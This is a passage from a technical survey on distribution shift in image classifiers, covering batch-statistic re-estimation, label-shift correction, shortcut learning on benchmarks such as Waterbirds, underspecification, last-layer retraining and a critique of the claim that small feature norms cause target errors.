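More recently, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested re-estimation on one network with 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10 at five severities each. Average accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points, with gains of 25.9 points for noise and 4.6 for weather effects. Accuracy under the most severe impulse noise rose from 27.1% to 63.7%. Re-estimation lowered accuracy in seven of the 75 conditions, all of them mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus. The network was already at least 90% accurate under these conditions, and the stored statistics presumably still fitted well. The losses were small, such as 0.8 points under the mildest brightness change.

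Larger batches gave higher accuracy in this test because their estimates are less noisy. On a subset of the corruptions, accuracy was 68.5% without re-estimation, 82.3% with re-estimation on batches of 32 images, and 83.6% with batches of 512.

A large batch can also give misleading statistics. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) points out that consecutive inputs are often related. For example, the camera on a self-driving car records mostly other cars on a motorway. Suppose every image in a batch shows a dog and one channel responds strongly to dogs. The batch mean for that channel is then high, and subtracting it removes the signal that would have distinguished the dogs from other animals in a mixed batch.

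*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports large losses of accuracy with Tent, a method that re-estimates the statistics and also adjusts γ and β to make the predictions more confident. Under the most severe corruptions of ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 was 18.0% accurate without adaptation. With Tent, accuracy fell to 2.1% when the images arrived one class after another. It fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes, when the images arrived one at a time.

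These figures don't isolate the effect of the batch statistics, because Tent also adjusts the network's scales and offsets to make its predictions more confident. With group normalisation, Tent makes only that adjustment, and accuracy on images in class order fell from 30.6% to 22.0%. The adjustment therefore lowers accuracy by itself, but the much larger collapse with batch normalisation supports Niu and colleagues' view that poor batch statistics are a major cause.

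Several repairs are meant to make the sample more representative. Gong and colleagues keep the stored statistics unless an image's own values differ from them by more than chance would explain. They update the stored values from a small memory of images balanced across predicted classes. On corrupted CIFAR-10, their method's error rate was 21.1% on a stream of related images and 17.6% on a shuffled one. *pFedBBN* (2025) describes a layer that keeps a separate mean and variance for each predicted class and averages them with equal weight. Both methods depend on predicted labels, which are less reliable under shift.

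A single image carries little information about a distribution. To handle images that arrive one at a time, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *The Batch Size Can Be One*, therefore derive a fixed direction for each class from the source model before any target data arrive. They then adapt the features towards these directions. They report that this method had the highest average accuracy of those they compared at batch size 1, on three corruption benchmarks and with four kinds of network.

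### Correcting for new class frequencies

Class frequencies can also cause errors in a network whose activations are all in the right place. Like the pneumonia detector, a classifier that has learned P(y | x) has the source's class frequencies built in. With S for source and T for target, Bayes' rule gives

P_S(y | x) = P_S(y) P(x | y) / P_S(x)

Label shift leaves P(x | y) unchanged, so writing the same rule for the target and dividing one equation by the other cancels it:

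P_T(y | x) = P_S(y | x) × P_T(y)/P_S(y) × P_S(x)/P_T(x)

The last factor is the same for every class, so one can correct a prediction by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, w(y) = P_T(y)/P_S(y), and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

Suppose a camera-trap classifier is trained in a forest where 80% of the animals are deer and 20% are foxes, then used in one where 30% are deer and 70% are foxes. For a blurry picture, it gives deer a probability of 0.7 and fox 0.3. To correct these probabilities, each is multiplied by the ratio of the animal's new frequency to its old one, which is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 for deer and 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for fox. This gives 0.2625 and 1.05, which rescale to 0.2 and 0.8, so the predicted label changes from deer to fox. If the classifier's probabilities were right in the old forest, the corrected ones are right in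 the new one, and choosing the more likely animal gives the highest possible average accuracy. However, the correction also makes the classifier mislabel more deer as foxes.

In a softmax, multiplying a class's probability by w has the same effect as adding log w to its logit. The correction therefore only changes the biases in the head, here by −0.98 for deer and +1.25 for fox, and leaves the feature vector of the blurry picture unchanged. If pictures of foxes look the same in both forests, their feature norms have the same distribution in both, so short features cannot explain errors of this kind. The average norm over all pictures may still change if deer and foxes produce features of different lengths.

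The correction needs trustworthy probabilities. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) notes that the probabilities from modern neural networks are generally not calibrated. If a network gives each picture in a group a 70% chance of being a deer, the share that are deer may be quite different from 70%. Calibrating the probabilities on labelled source data first helps considerably.

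### Estimating the new frequencies

The developer usually doesn't know how common foxes are in the new forest. Counting the classifier's predictions isn't enough because the classifier makes mistakes. Lipton and colleagues' estimate also uses the rates of those mistakes, which the developer can measure on labelled source data. If pictures within a class look the same in both domains, a fixed classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rates in both.

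Suppose that on source pictures held back from training, the classifier labels 10% of deer as foxes and 60% of foxes as foxes. In the new forest, it labels 45% of all animals as foxes. If the true share of foxes is q, then

0.45 = 0.1 × (1 − q) + 0.6 × q

which gives q = 0.7. The raw count of 45% was far too low because the classifier misses so many foxes.

With more classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. The confusion matrix C records how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs in the source:

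| | True deer | True fox |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted deer | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Predicted fox | 0.08 | 0.12 |

If μ now stands for the list of predicted class frequencies in the target, here 0.55 and 0.45, then μ = C w, and the estimate is

w = C⁻¹ μ

Solving this gives 0.375 and 3.5 again. The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as C has an inverse. C would have no inverse if the classifier were equally likely to label a deer or a fox as a fox, because its predictions would then carry no information about the mix.

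A matrix that is close to having no inverse makes the estimate unstable. In the example, a sampling error of 1 point in the predicted share of foxes becomes an error of 2 points in q, because the two rates, 60% and 10%, are 50 points apart. If they were 10 points apart, it would become 10 points. Lipton and colleagues prove a general bound that holds with high probability:

squared error of w ≤ (c / s²) × (|w|² log n / n + k log m / m)

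Here c is a constant, s is the smallest singular value of C (a measure of how far C is from having no inverse), n and m are the numbers of source and target examples, and k is the number of classes. The |w|² term means a larger shift requires more labelled source data. For rare classes, the estimate can be negative, in which case Lipton and colleagues set it to 0. They then retrain the classifier, weighting each source example by w(y). Because the estimate is noisy, they suggest correcting only after a statistical test detects a change in the frequencies of the predicted classes.

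*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) describes two ways to reduce the noise. One adds a penalty that keeps the weights close to 1. The other replaces the matrix with maximum likelihood. It starts from a guess at the new frequencies, corrects every target prediction by the ratio rule, averages the corrected probabilities to get a better guess, and repeats. This needs no retraining, but it relies on the network's probabilities being accurate. With suitable calibration, it outperformed both matrix-based methods in the tests reported in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration*.

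All these estimates fail if the pictures within a class have changed as well. Suppose fog in the new forest lowers the share of foxes that the classifier recognises from 60% to 40%. It then labels 31% of the animals as foxes, and the equation gives q = 0.42, although the true share is 0.7. *RLSbench* (2023) studies such cases under the name "relaxed label shift", where class frequencies change freely and the appearance of each class changes somewhat. It scores the estimated frequencies separately from the final accuracy, which helps show which of the two steps failed.

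Developers can partly check the assumption without target labels. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source examples by the estimated w and comparing them with the target inputs. If only the class frequencies have changed, the two sets should match apart from sampling error. In the fog example they would differ, because no weighting of clear pictures would make them look like a set of foggy ones.

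### A changed labelling rule

No such check can rule out concept shift. For example, software might read the size of a lung nodule from a scan and decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist. In the training data, doctors referred every patient with a nodule above 10 mm. A new clinic sees the same mix of sizes, and 30% of its nodules are between 6 and 10 mm. In world A, the clinic uses the 10 mm threshold. In world B, it follows a new guideline and refers everyone with a nodule above 6 mm.

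The labelled training data are the same in both worlds, and so are the unlabelled scans from the clinic. Any adaptation method therefore receives the same data in both and produces the same classifier. For each nodule between 6 and 10 mm, that classifier's answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so

error in world A + error in world B ≥ 30%

The unadapted classifier's error is 0% in world A and 30% in world B. Any classifier that does better in B does worse in A, and every classifier has an error of at least 15% in at least one of them. Randomizing the method doesn't help, because its average error is still at least 15% in one of the two worlds.

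Methods that only estimate the classifier's accuracy have the same problem, since they must give the same estimate in both worlds, although the true accuracy is 100% in one and 70% in the other. The feature vectors are also identical, because the network computes them from the scans alone. A warning system based on feature norms would therefore behave the same way in both worlds.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this result. If nothing is known about the classifier, one can estimate its target accuracy only when the source data, the unlabelled target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together uniquely determine P_T(y | x). So no single method works for every kind of shift.

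It can be impossible to tell covariate shift from label shift using unlabelled data. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier whose only input is whether the patient coughs. Suppose that 10% of past patients had pneumonia, and that 80% of those with pneumonia and 20% of the others coughed. Then 26% of all patients coughed, and a patient with a cough had a 31% chance of pneumonia. This winter, 50% of patients cough. Under covariate shift, perhaps because of dry air, the chance of pneumonia given a cough is still 31%. Under label shift, the extra coughing must come from extra pneumonia, so half of all patients now have it and the chance given a cough is 80%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data, but they lead to opposite predictions for every patient who coughs.

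Unlabelled data become useful when the developer has grounds for restricting the possible changes. According to *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020), a change in P(x | y) generally cannot be identified from unlabelled target data, but it can be in some cases, such as when the inputs of each class are only shifted and rescaled. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2023) assumes instead that only a few hidden factors behind the data change between domains, and in restricted ways. It proves that the target's joint distribution of inputs and labels can then be recovered. Both results depend on assumptions that cannot be fully verified without target labels.

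A few labelled scans can reveal a change in the labelling rule that no number of unlabelled scans could. In the nodule example, one labelled scan from the disputed range is enough to distinguish the two possibilities, and ten scans chosen at random have a 97% chance of including one. Real changes are less clear-cut and need more labels, partly because doctors disagree even under the same guideline. The best way to isolate the cause is to ask the new clinic's doctors to relabel some of the old training scans. Because the scans are the same, any systematic difference from the old labels must come from how people assign them.

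## Cues that predict the label only in the training data

A classifier can fail in a new domain even when the labelling rule stays the same, because it may never have learned that rule. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) point out in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that most ImageNet pictures of a tench, a freshwater fish, also show the fisherman holding it. A network can classify most of these pictures correctly by recognising the fisherman, but it will then miss a tench in an aquarium. In such shortcut learning, the network relies on a spurious feature like the fisherman, which goes with the label only in the training data, instead of core features like the shape and colour of the fish, which go with the label everywhere.

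### How training picks up a shortcut

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in 95% of the training pictures the background matches the bird: water for waterbirds, land for landbirds. Write y = 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, b = 1 for water and −1 for land, and c = 1 or −1 for the network's reading of the bird itself. A minimal classifier computes

logit = u c + v b

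and answers "waterbird" if the logit is positive. Its training loss on each picture is log(1 + exp(−y × logit)), which is small when the logit is large and has the right sign.

Gradient descent starts with u and v near 0 and repeatedly changes each weight in proportion to how steeply the loss falls as that weight grows. The initial slope for v is half the average of y × b, or ½ × (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.45. Birds are harder to recognise than lakes, so suppose that early in training c is right for only 70% of the pictures. The slope for u is then ½ × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.2, so v, the weight on the background, grows more than twice as fast as u. The background alone can lower the average loss from 0.69 to 0.20, which leaves much less loss to remove by using the bird.

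In deployment, the background may be unrelated to the bird. A classifier that uses only the background is then right half the time, and its average loss rises to 1.52. That is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each answer a probability of 50%, because it is 95% confident in each of its mistakes. The bird is still visible in every picture, so this is a covariate shift. But for a classifier that responds only to the background, it amounts to a concept shift, because water no longer predicts "waterbird".

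### Waterbirds on land

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied this in a controlled experiment in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They placed photographed birds on landscapes from another collection to make a data set called Waterbirds. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 with standard training had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, called worst-group accuracy, was only 60.0%. The average stays high because the mismatched combinations are rare.

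The problem doesn't show up in training accuracy either, because the fully trained network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the network correctly classified only 7.1% of the training images and 6.7% of the test images in its worst group, although its average test accuracy was already 93.8%. So the network seems to learn the common pattern first and fit the exceptions later. It probably memorises some of them, since it still misclassifies many new ones.

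Networks trained on the same images can do better. Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the loss of whichever group had the highest loss, with a strong penalty on large weights. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6%, and average accuracy was still 96.6%. But this method requires a group label for every training image, so somebody has to identify the shortcut in advance.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

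Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems to train networks to detect pneumonia and test them at hospitals outside the training data. Kirichenko and colleagues cite this study as an especially alarming case of shortcut learning, because the networks relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the scans.

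A token in an X-ray can identify the hospital, and therefore the base rate of pneumonia, even though it carries no information about the patient's lungs. Suppose half of the training X-rays come from hospital A, where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 2% do. Given one random patient with pneumonia and one without from the combined data, a classifier that recognises only the token, and breaks ties at random, ranks the patient with pneumonia higher 76% of the time. It would therefore look useful if tested on new patients from both hospitals together. Within any one hospital, all the tokens are the same, so the figure drops to 50%.

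Hospitals also differ in their patients and equipment, so lower accuracy at a new hospital does not by itself prove that a network used a shortcut. Waterbirds provides clearer evidence because the researchers chose the backgrounds.

### Equal accuracy on the source, different accuracy elsewhere

If every waterbird in the training data were on water and every landbird on land, a classifier that used the bird and one that used the background could have identical source accuracy, and nothing in the source data would favour the one that used the bird. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on source test data. Which model it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines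 the random choices in training.

They distinguish underspecification from cases where the most accurate source classifier has to use the shortcut. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture does not show, so a network that ignored the ink would be less accurate on the source data. All well-trained networks should then share the defect, whereas underspecification can give networks from the same training procedure different defects.

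To look for such differences, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million images, with different seeds and starting weights for the new layer. The table gives mean accuracy and standard deviation in per cent, with all corruptions at their highest severity.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
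|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Contrast corruption | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Brightness corruption | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

If accuracies follow a normal distribution, about 95% of such ResNet-50s have accuracies within half a point of each other on ordinary images, but between 15% and 24% on pixelated ones. Source accuracy poorly predicted which networks would do well on corrupted images. This is consistent with accuracy on the line, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose source accuracies differed widely. The source accuracies here are nearly equal, so the differences in accuracy on corrupted images are mostly scatter around the line.

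Pairs of ResNet-50s also predicted different labels for 51% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of the ImageNet images from the same classes. Part of that increase is due to lower accuracy, since two networks that both misclassify an image can predict different wrong labels.

The random seed can change how strongly a model relies on a particular shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of the language model BERT with different random seeds to rate how similar two sentences are. For a range of professions, they then checked whether each version rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking". The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, while their scores on the ordinary test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

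Medical networks can differ in the same way. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. Only 287 images came from that camera, but a statistical test suggested that the small sample did not explain all of the extra variation (p = 0.007).

### Whether the features or the head fail

A shortcut could enter the network in the extractor or in the head. The extractor may have discarded the information about the bird, so that no head can recover it. Or the feature vector may describe both the bird and the background, and the head may give the background too much weight.

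To test whether networks had learned to recognise the birds, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary Waterbirds images had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on grey ones. A network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds scored 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5% on the grey images, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

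They also found that a network's logit for an image is close to the sum of its logits for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a feature vector has four entries, which respond to waterbirds, landbirds, water and land. A waterbird on land gives (2, 0, 0, 3). If the head adds the entries for waterbirds and water and subtracts the other two, the logit for "waterbird" is 2 − 3 = −1, and the network predicts "landbird". On a grey background, the vector is (2, 0, 0, 0) and the prediction is correct. If the head multiplied the two background entries by 0.2, the logit on land would be 2 − 0.6 = 1.4, so the network would predict "waterbird" from the same feature vector.

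Kirichenko and colleagues look for such a head with a method called deep feature reweighting. They freeze the extractor, discard the old head and fit a new one by logistic regression on a small labelled set in which all groups are equally common. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after retraining.

| Task | Spurious feature | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9 → 92.9 | 98.1 → 94.2 |
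| CelebA: blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 → 88.3 | 95.3 → 91.3 |
| MultiNLI: whether two sentences agree | Negation words | 65.9 → 74.7 | 82.8 → 82.1 |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mentions of social groups | 55.6 → 70.1 | 92.1 → 87.2 |

The average falls because it reflects the mix of groups in the training data, where the shortcut really does help.

These results depend on good features. The networks in the table started from pretrained weights. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network from random weights, a new head raised worst-group accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, the same procedure raised it from 39.8% to 85.0%. They also built images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck. When the digit predicted the vehicle perfectly in training, the network did not learn to recognise the vehicles well enough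 for a new head to work.

Retraining the head also helps less against some other shifts. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the head of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on ordinary images and copies with altered textures. Accuracy on the renditions in ImageNet-R rose from 23.8% to 27.2%, nearly the 27.6% of a network trained on those images from scratch. On the corruptions in ImageNet-C, it rose only from 39.8% to 40.7%, compared with 45.7% for training from scratch. Much of the problem with corrupted images therefore seems to be in the features.

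*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### What a balanced retraining set contributes

Several researchers had reported that retraining the head helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their first hypothesis required the feature vectors of each class to collapse onto a single point during training, but this did not happen within the usual length of training on any of four benchmarks, including Waterbirds. They had suspected that the largest groups would determine this point and that the features of new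 images would not collapse, so a head fitted to new images might be less biased.

They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training and for retraining the head, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining tended to help only when the held-out data was better balanced than the original training data. Methods that seemed to work without group labels mostly improved the balance indirectly. One of them gives more weight to examples that the original network gets wrong, many of which come from minority groups.

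Retraining only the head on data with a given balance gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on data with that balance. Across the ratios, the two accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. So retraining only the head has no special advantage beyond needing less computation. The result still supports Kirichenko and colleagues' main point, because features learned from unbalanced data were nearly as useful as those learned from balanced data.

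### Feature contamination

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, argue that training can damage the features themselves, even without a shortcut. In their theoretical model, an input is the sum of many core and background features:

x = y × (core features) +

The label y is 1 or −1, and each feature has its own direction and a random strength. The core features always determine the label, and the background features are independent of it. All strengths lie between 0 and 1 in training, but the background strengths become negative in deployment. This change would not affect a classifier that ignored the background features.

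A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons learns the background anyway. During training, many neurons come to respond almost entirely to one class. Suppose a neuron is active for 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds. Gradient descent adjusts its weights only on the inputs that activate it. Among these, the waterbirds raise its weight on each background feature and the landbirds lower it, by the same average amount per image. If the classes are equally common, there are nine increases for every decrease, so the weight grows. In a linear network, every input affects the weights, so the increases and decreases cancel.

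Suppose the core features now contribute 2 to this neuron's sum for a typical waterbird, and the background contributes 1. If the shift changes the background's contribution to −1, the output drops from 3 to 1. If it changes to −2.5, the sum is −0.5, so the output is 0 and no head can use that neuron to identify the bird. Zhang and colleagues prove that in their model, the loss on source data becomes very small while the loss under the shift stays large.

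They also experimented on real images, taking CLIP and other pretrained image networks that withstand shifts well and training new networks of the same design to reproduce their feature vectors on source images. They then used source labels to fit a linear head to each set of features. The copies had similar source accuracy to the originals, but on shifted versions of ImageNet they closed only about half of the average gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. The copies did worse on two other data sets.

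This shows that features can match well on the source and still differ under a shift, but it doesn't establish contamination as the cause. The copies learned only from source images, so their training didn't determine what they should compute for other inputs. Zhang and colleagues do find signs of their mechanism in deep networks, where neurons in the copies respond strongly to only a few classes and distinguish between classes less sharply on shifted images. But other kinds of damage to the features could produce the same drop.

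The two lines of research also measure different things, because Zhang and colleagues fit their heads to source data, while Kirichenko and colleagues use data in which the shortcut no longer works. A feature vector may contain enough information for a good head even when fitting to source data does not produce one. Pretraining may explain some of the remaining difference. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on varied data keeps background features but makes them combine linearly with core features, so they interfere less. This would explain both the additive logits on Waterbirds and the poor results there without pretraining, although 4,795 images may be too few to learn good features from scratch.

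### Long feature vectors that give the wrong answer

Feature contamination could produce the pattern that Xu and colleagues describe. If a new background lowers the activations that enter the head, the feature vector becomes shorter and carries less information about the object. The vector is then short because the neurons mix object and background, and lengthening it by a constant factor would not restore an activation that has dropped to 0.

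A shortcut can cause errors without shortening the feature vector. In the four-entry example, a waterbird on water gives (2, 0, 3, 0) and a waterbird on land gives (2, 0, 0, 3). Both vectors have length √13, or about 3.6, but the network classifies only the first correctly. If the response to the land is 6 instead of 3, the length rises from 3.6 to 6.3 and the logit falls to −4, which makes the network 98% confident that the waterbird is a landbird.

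The retraining results support the same conclusion. On Waterbirds, the new head corrected most of the worst-group errors without changing the extractor. The feature vectors were exactly as long as before, so short vectors cannot have caused the errors it corrected.

Training a network to be more confident on target data can strengthen its reliance on a shortcut. *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyses a linear classifier with a core feature and a spurious feature that is independent of the label in the target data. Training on unlabelled target data pushes the classifier's output t away from 0 by minimising the average of exp(−|t|).

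Suppose the core feature contributes 3 to the output and the spurious feature randomly adds or subtracts 1. The average loss is 0.077, compared with 0.050 without the spurious feature, so training reduces the spurious feature's weight. If the core feature contributes nothing, the loss is 0.37, compared with 1 without the spurious feature, so training increases that weight. Chen and colleagues prove that training eliminates the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature if the core feature separates the data well and the original classifier is accurate enough on the target and does not rely too heavily on the spurious feature. Without these conditions, the classifier can become more confident while relying more on a feature that is useless in the target.

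## The claim that shifted inputs fail because their feature norms are small

Xu and colleagues argue that a network loses accuracy on the target mainly because target images produce short feature vectors. They support this with a plot of the features, an assumption borrowed from research on shrinking networks, and experiments that lengthen the features. A network can also mislabel an image that produces a long feature vector, such as a waterbird on land.

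### Target images near the origin

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, an early draft of the same paper, plotted features from VisDA2017. This benchmark's source domain consists of 152,397 images rendered from 3D models, and its target domain consists of 55,388 photographs of the same 12 kinds of object. A feature vector with hundreds of entries can't be plotted directly, so the researchers reduced it to two entries and retrained a source-only model. Each image then becomes a point in a plane, and the point's distance and direction from the origin are the norm and direction of the image's feature vector.

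If the biases in the head are small, each class occupies a wedge of this plane, and all the wedges meet at the origin. Target images tend to crowd near the origin, where a small movement can take a point from one class's wedge into another's. Xu and colleagues attribute the network's erratic predictions to this. They prefer this kind of plot to t-SNE, a popular method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, because the empty space in a t-SNE plot does not show how similar two clusters are.

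They went on to adapt a different network from the two-entry one, and when they varied the size of the feature vector, they used between 500 and 2,000 entries. Twelve classes in a plane have only 30° each on average. If the wedges are equal, a feature vector of length 10 that points along its class vector is 2.6 away from the nearest boundary. In a space with many dimensions, all twelve class vectors can be at right angles to one another, and the distance is then 7.1. Reducing the features to two entries therefore tends to move images from both domains closer to a boundary. The paper has no table of average source and target norms in the full-size network, so the plot shows a pattern in one transfer but not how large the difference in norms is at full size.

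*Latent Space Regularization for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Semantic Segmentation* (2021) repeats the finding for networks that label every pixel of an image. It cites earlier work on image classification for the claim that target norms tend to be smaller, so it is not an independent measurement. It also suggests that frequent classes can have longer features than rare ones, which is another reason an average norm might fall. Suppose cars have an average norm of 20 and plants one of 10. If the share of cars drops from 80% in the source to 20% in the target, the average norm drops from 18 to 12, even though the average for each class is unchanged. Average norms should therefore be compared class by class.

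### Misaligned norms or small norms

Xu and colleagues consider two explanations for the pattern. Under the misaligned-feature-norm hypothesis, accuracy falls because the average norms of the two domains differ. If this is right, giving both domains the same average should help about equally whatever that average is. Under the smaller-feature-norm hypothesis, accuracy falls because the target features have small norms and carry too little information for the task. If this is right, increasing those norms should help even when the two averages still differ.

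Suppose the average feature norm is 20 in the source and 10 in the target. The hypotheses predict different results when training changes these averages.

| New source average | New target average | Misaligned norms | Small norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Accuracy improves | No improvement |
| 25 | 25 | Accuracy improves by about as much | Accuracy improves |
| 35 | 25 | No improvement | Accuracy improves |

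Xu and colleagues favour the smaller-feature-norm hypothesis, partly because target accuracy rose as they trained both domains towards a larger shared norm, up to a point. They conclude that exact alignment is unnecessary once the target features have large enough norms.

Xu and colleagues also argue from network depth in their early draft. ResNet-101 transfers better than the shallower ResNet-50, and its additional layers produce activations with larger norms in the middle of the network. They hoped that imposing large norms near the end of a network would imitate those layers. This is weak support, because a deeper network differs from a shallower one in many other ways. It is also usually more accurate on the source data, which by itself predicts higher accuracy on the target data.

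The predictions in the table cannot show whether the features' length or direction caused the errors, because training that lengthens the features can also change their direction.

### Shorter features, more errors and the cause of errors

Xu and colleagues' wording became stronger between the two versions of the paper. In the draft, the network's poor discrimination on the target "mainly reflects in" its lower feature norms. In the version published at a computer vision conference in 2019, it "mainly stems from its much smaller feature norms". The later wording combines three claims that need different evidence:

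- **Norms fall.** Target images have shorter feature vectors than source images. Anyone can check this without target labels by measuring both sets.
- **A low norm predicts error.** Among target images, the network misclassifies those with short feature vectors more often. Checking this requires target labels.
- **A low norm causes error.** The network misclassifies some images because their vectors are short, and would classify them correctly if the vectors were longer but otherwise the same. Checking this requires an experiment that changes the length and keeps the direction constant.

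Norms can fall without predicting which target images the network gets wrong. Suppose 1,000 source images all have norms near 20 and the network classifies 95% of them correctly, while 1,000 target images all have norms near 10 and it classifies 60% of them correctly. In the combined set, 400 of the 450 errors are on images with small norms, so the norm appears to predict error well. But if the correctly classified target images have the same norms as the misclassified ones, the norm only identifies the domain and can't help a user who has only target images decide which predictions to trust.

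Conversely, misclassified images could have shorter feature vectors within each domain while the two domains have the same average norm. The norm would then be a useful warning sign, but a fall in norms could not explain why accuracy is lower on the target domain.

### When a short vector gets the wrong label

As in the dog example, shortening a feature vector can change the label only if the biases differ or something else disturbs the vector. An example with two classes shows how short the vector has to be. The weight vectors have length 1 and lie at 0° and 90°, and an image's feature vector lies at 30°, closer to the first class. Without biases, the first class leads the second by

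lead = |f| × (cos 30° − cos 60°) = 0.366 × |f|

Shortening the vector from 10 to 2 lowers the probability of the first class from 0.975 to 0.675, and the label stays the same.

If the second class has a bias of 1, the lead is 3.66 − 1 = 2.66 at length 10 and 0.73 − 1 = −0.27 at length 2, so the short vector gets the second class's label. The label changes when the length drops below 1/0.366, or about 2.7.

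A disturbance to the feature vector can also change the label. Without biases, the boundary between the classes is the line at 45°, which is 15° from the feature vector. The distance from the end of the vector to the boundary is |f| × sin 15°, which is 2.59 for the long vector and 0.52 for the short one. The table shows how often the vector crosses the boundary under a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and under one whose standard deviation is proportional to the vector's length.

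| Length | Distance to boundary | Errors, disturbance of 1 | Errors, disturbance of 10% of the length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.59 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 30% | 0.5% |

Short vectors are fragile only if the disturbance does not shrink along with them. This condition applies to Xu and colleagues' explanation of their plot, which is that target images near the origin are vulnerable to small changes of angle. In the example, the boundary is 15° away from both vectors, so either label changes after the same turn. But the same movement of 0.52 can turn the short vector by 15° and the long one by only about 3°.

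Whether lengthening the feature vector helps also depends on where the disturbance enters. Suppose the disturbance is already part of the vector, because photographs of the same kind of object differ from one another. Multiplying every short vector by 5 then raises the average distance from the boundary from 0.52 to 2.59, but it also raises the standard deviation from 1 to 5, so the error rate stays at 30%. To reduce the errors, training would have to strengthen the part of the vector that identifies the class relative to the variation within the class. If the disturbance is instead a bias in the head, which comes after the feature vector, lengthening the vector helps.

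Many shifts will change both the direction and the length of the feature vector. The long vector in the example has the entries 8.7 and 5. If the photographs lack some detail that the network uses to recognise the first class, the first entry might drop to 4. The vector's length then falls from 10 to 6.4, and the network outputs the second class. Someone who measured only the norms would see a short vector and an error, as the smaller-feature-norm hypothesis predicts. But stretching the vector back to length 10 gives entries of 6.2 and 7.8, and the label is still wrong.

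To estimate how many errors length alone causes in a network with biases, an experimenter could rescale every target feature vector to a typical source length and count how many predicted labels become correct.

### Poor photographs of faces

The idea that the feature norm reflects how much a network can recognize in an image is older than Xu and colleagues' paper. By 2017, researchers had noticed that face-recognition networks trained with a softmax loss produce features with small norms for blurred faces and faces in extreme poses. *Contraction Mapping of Feature Norms for Classifier Learning on the Data* (2020) describes this earlier work and mentions that poor-quality iris scans usually have small norms too. *CosFace* (2018) attributes the pattern to training, in which the network increases the feature norms of easy examples much more than those of hard ones because this reduces the loss.

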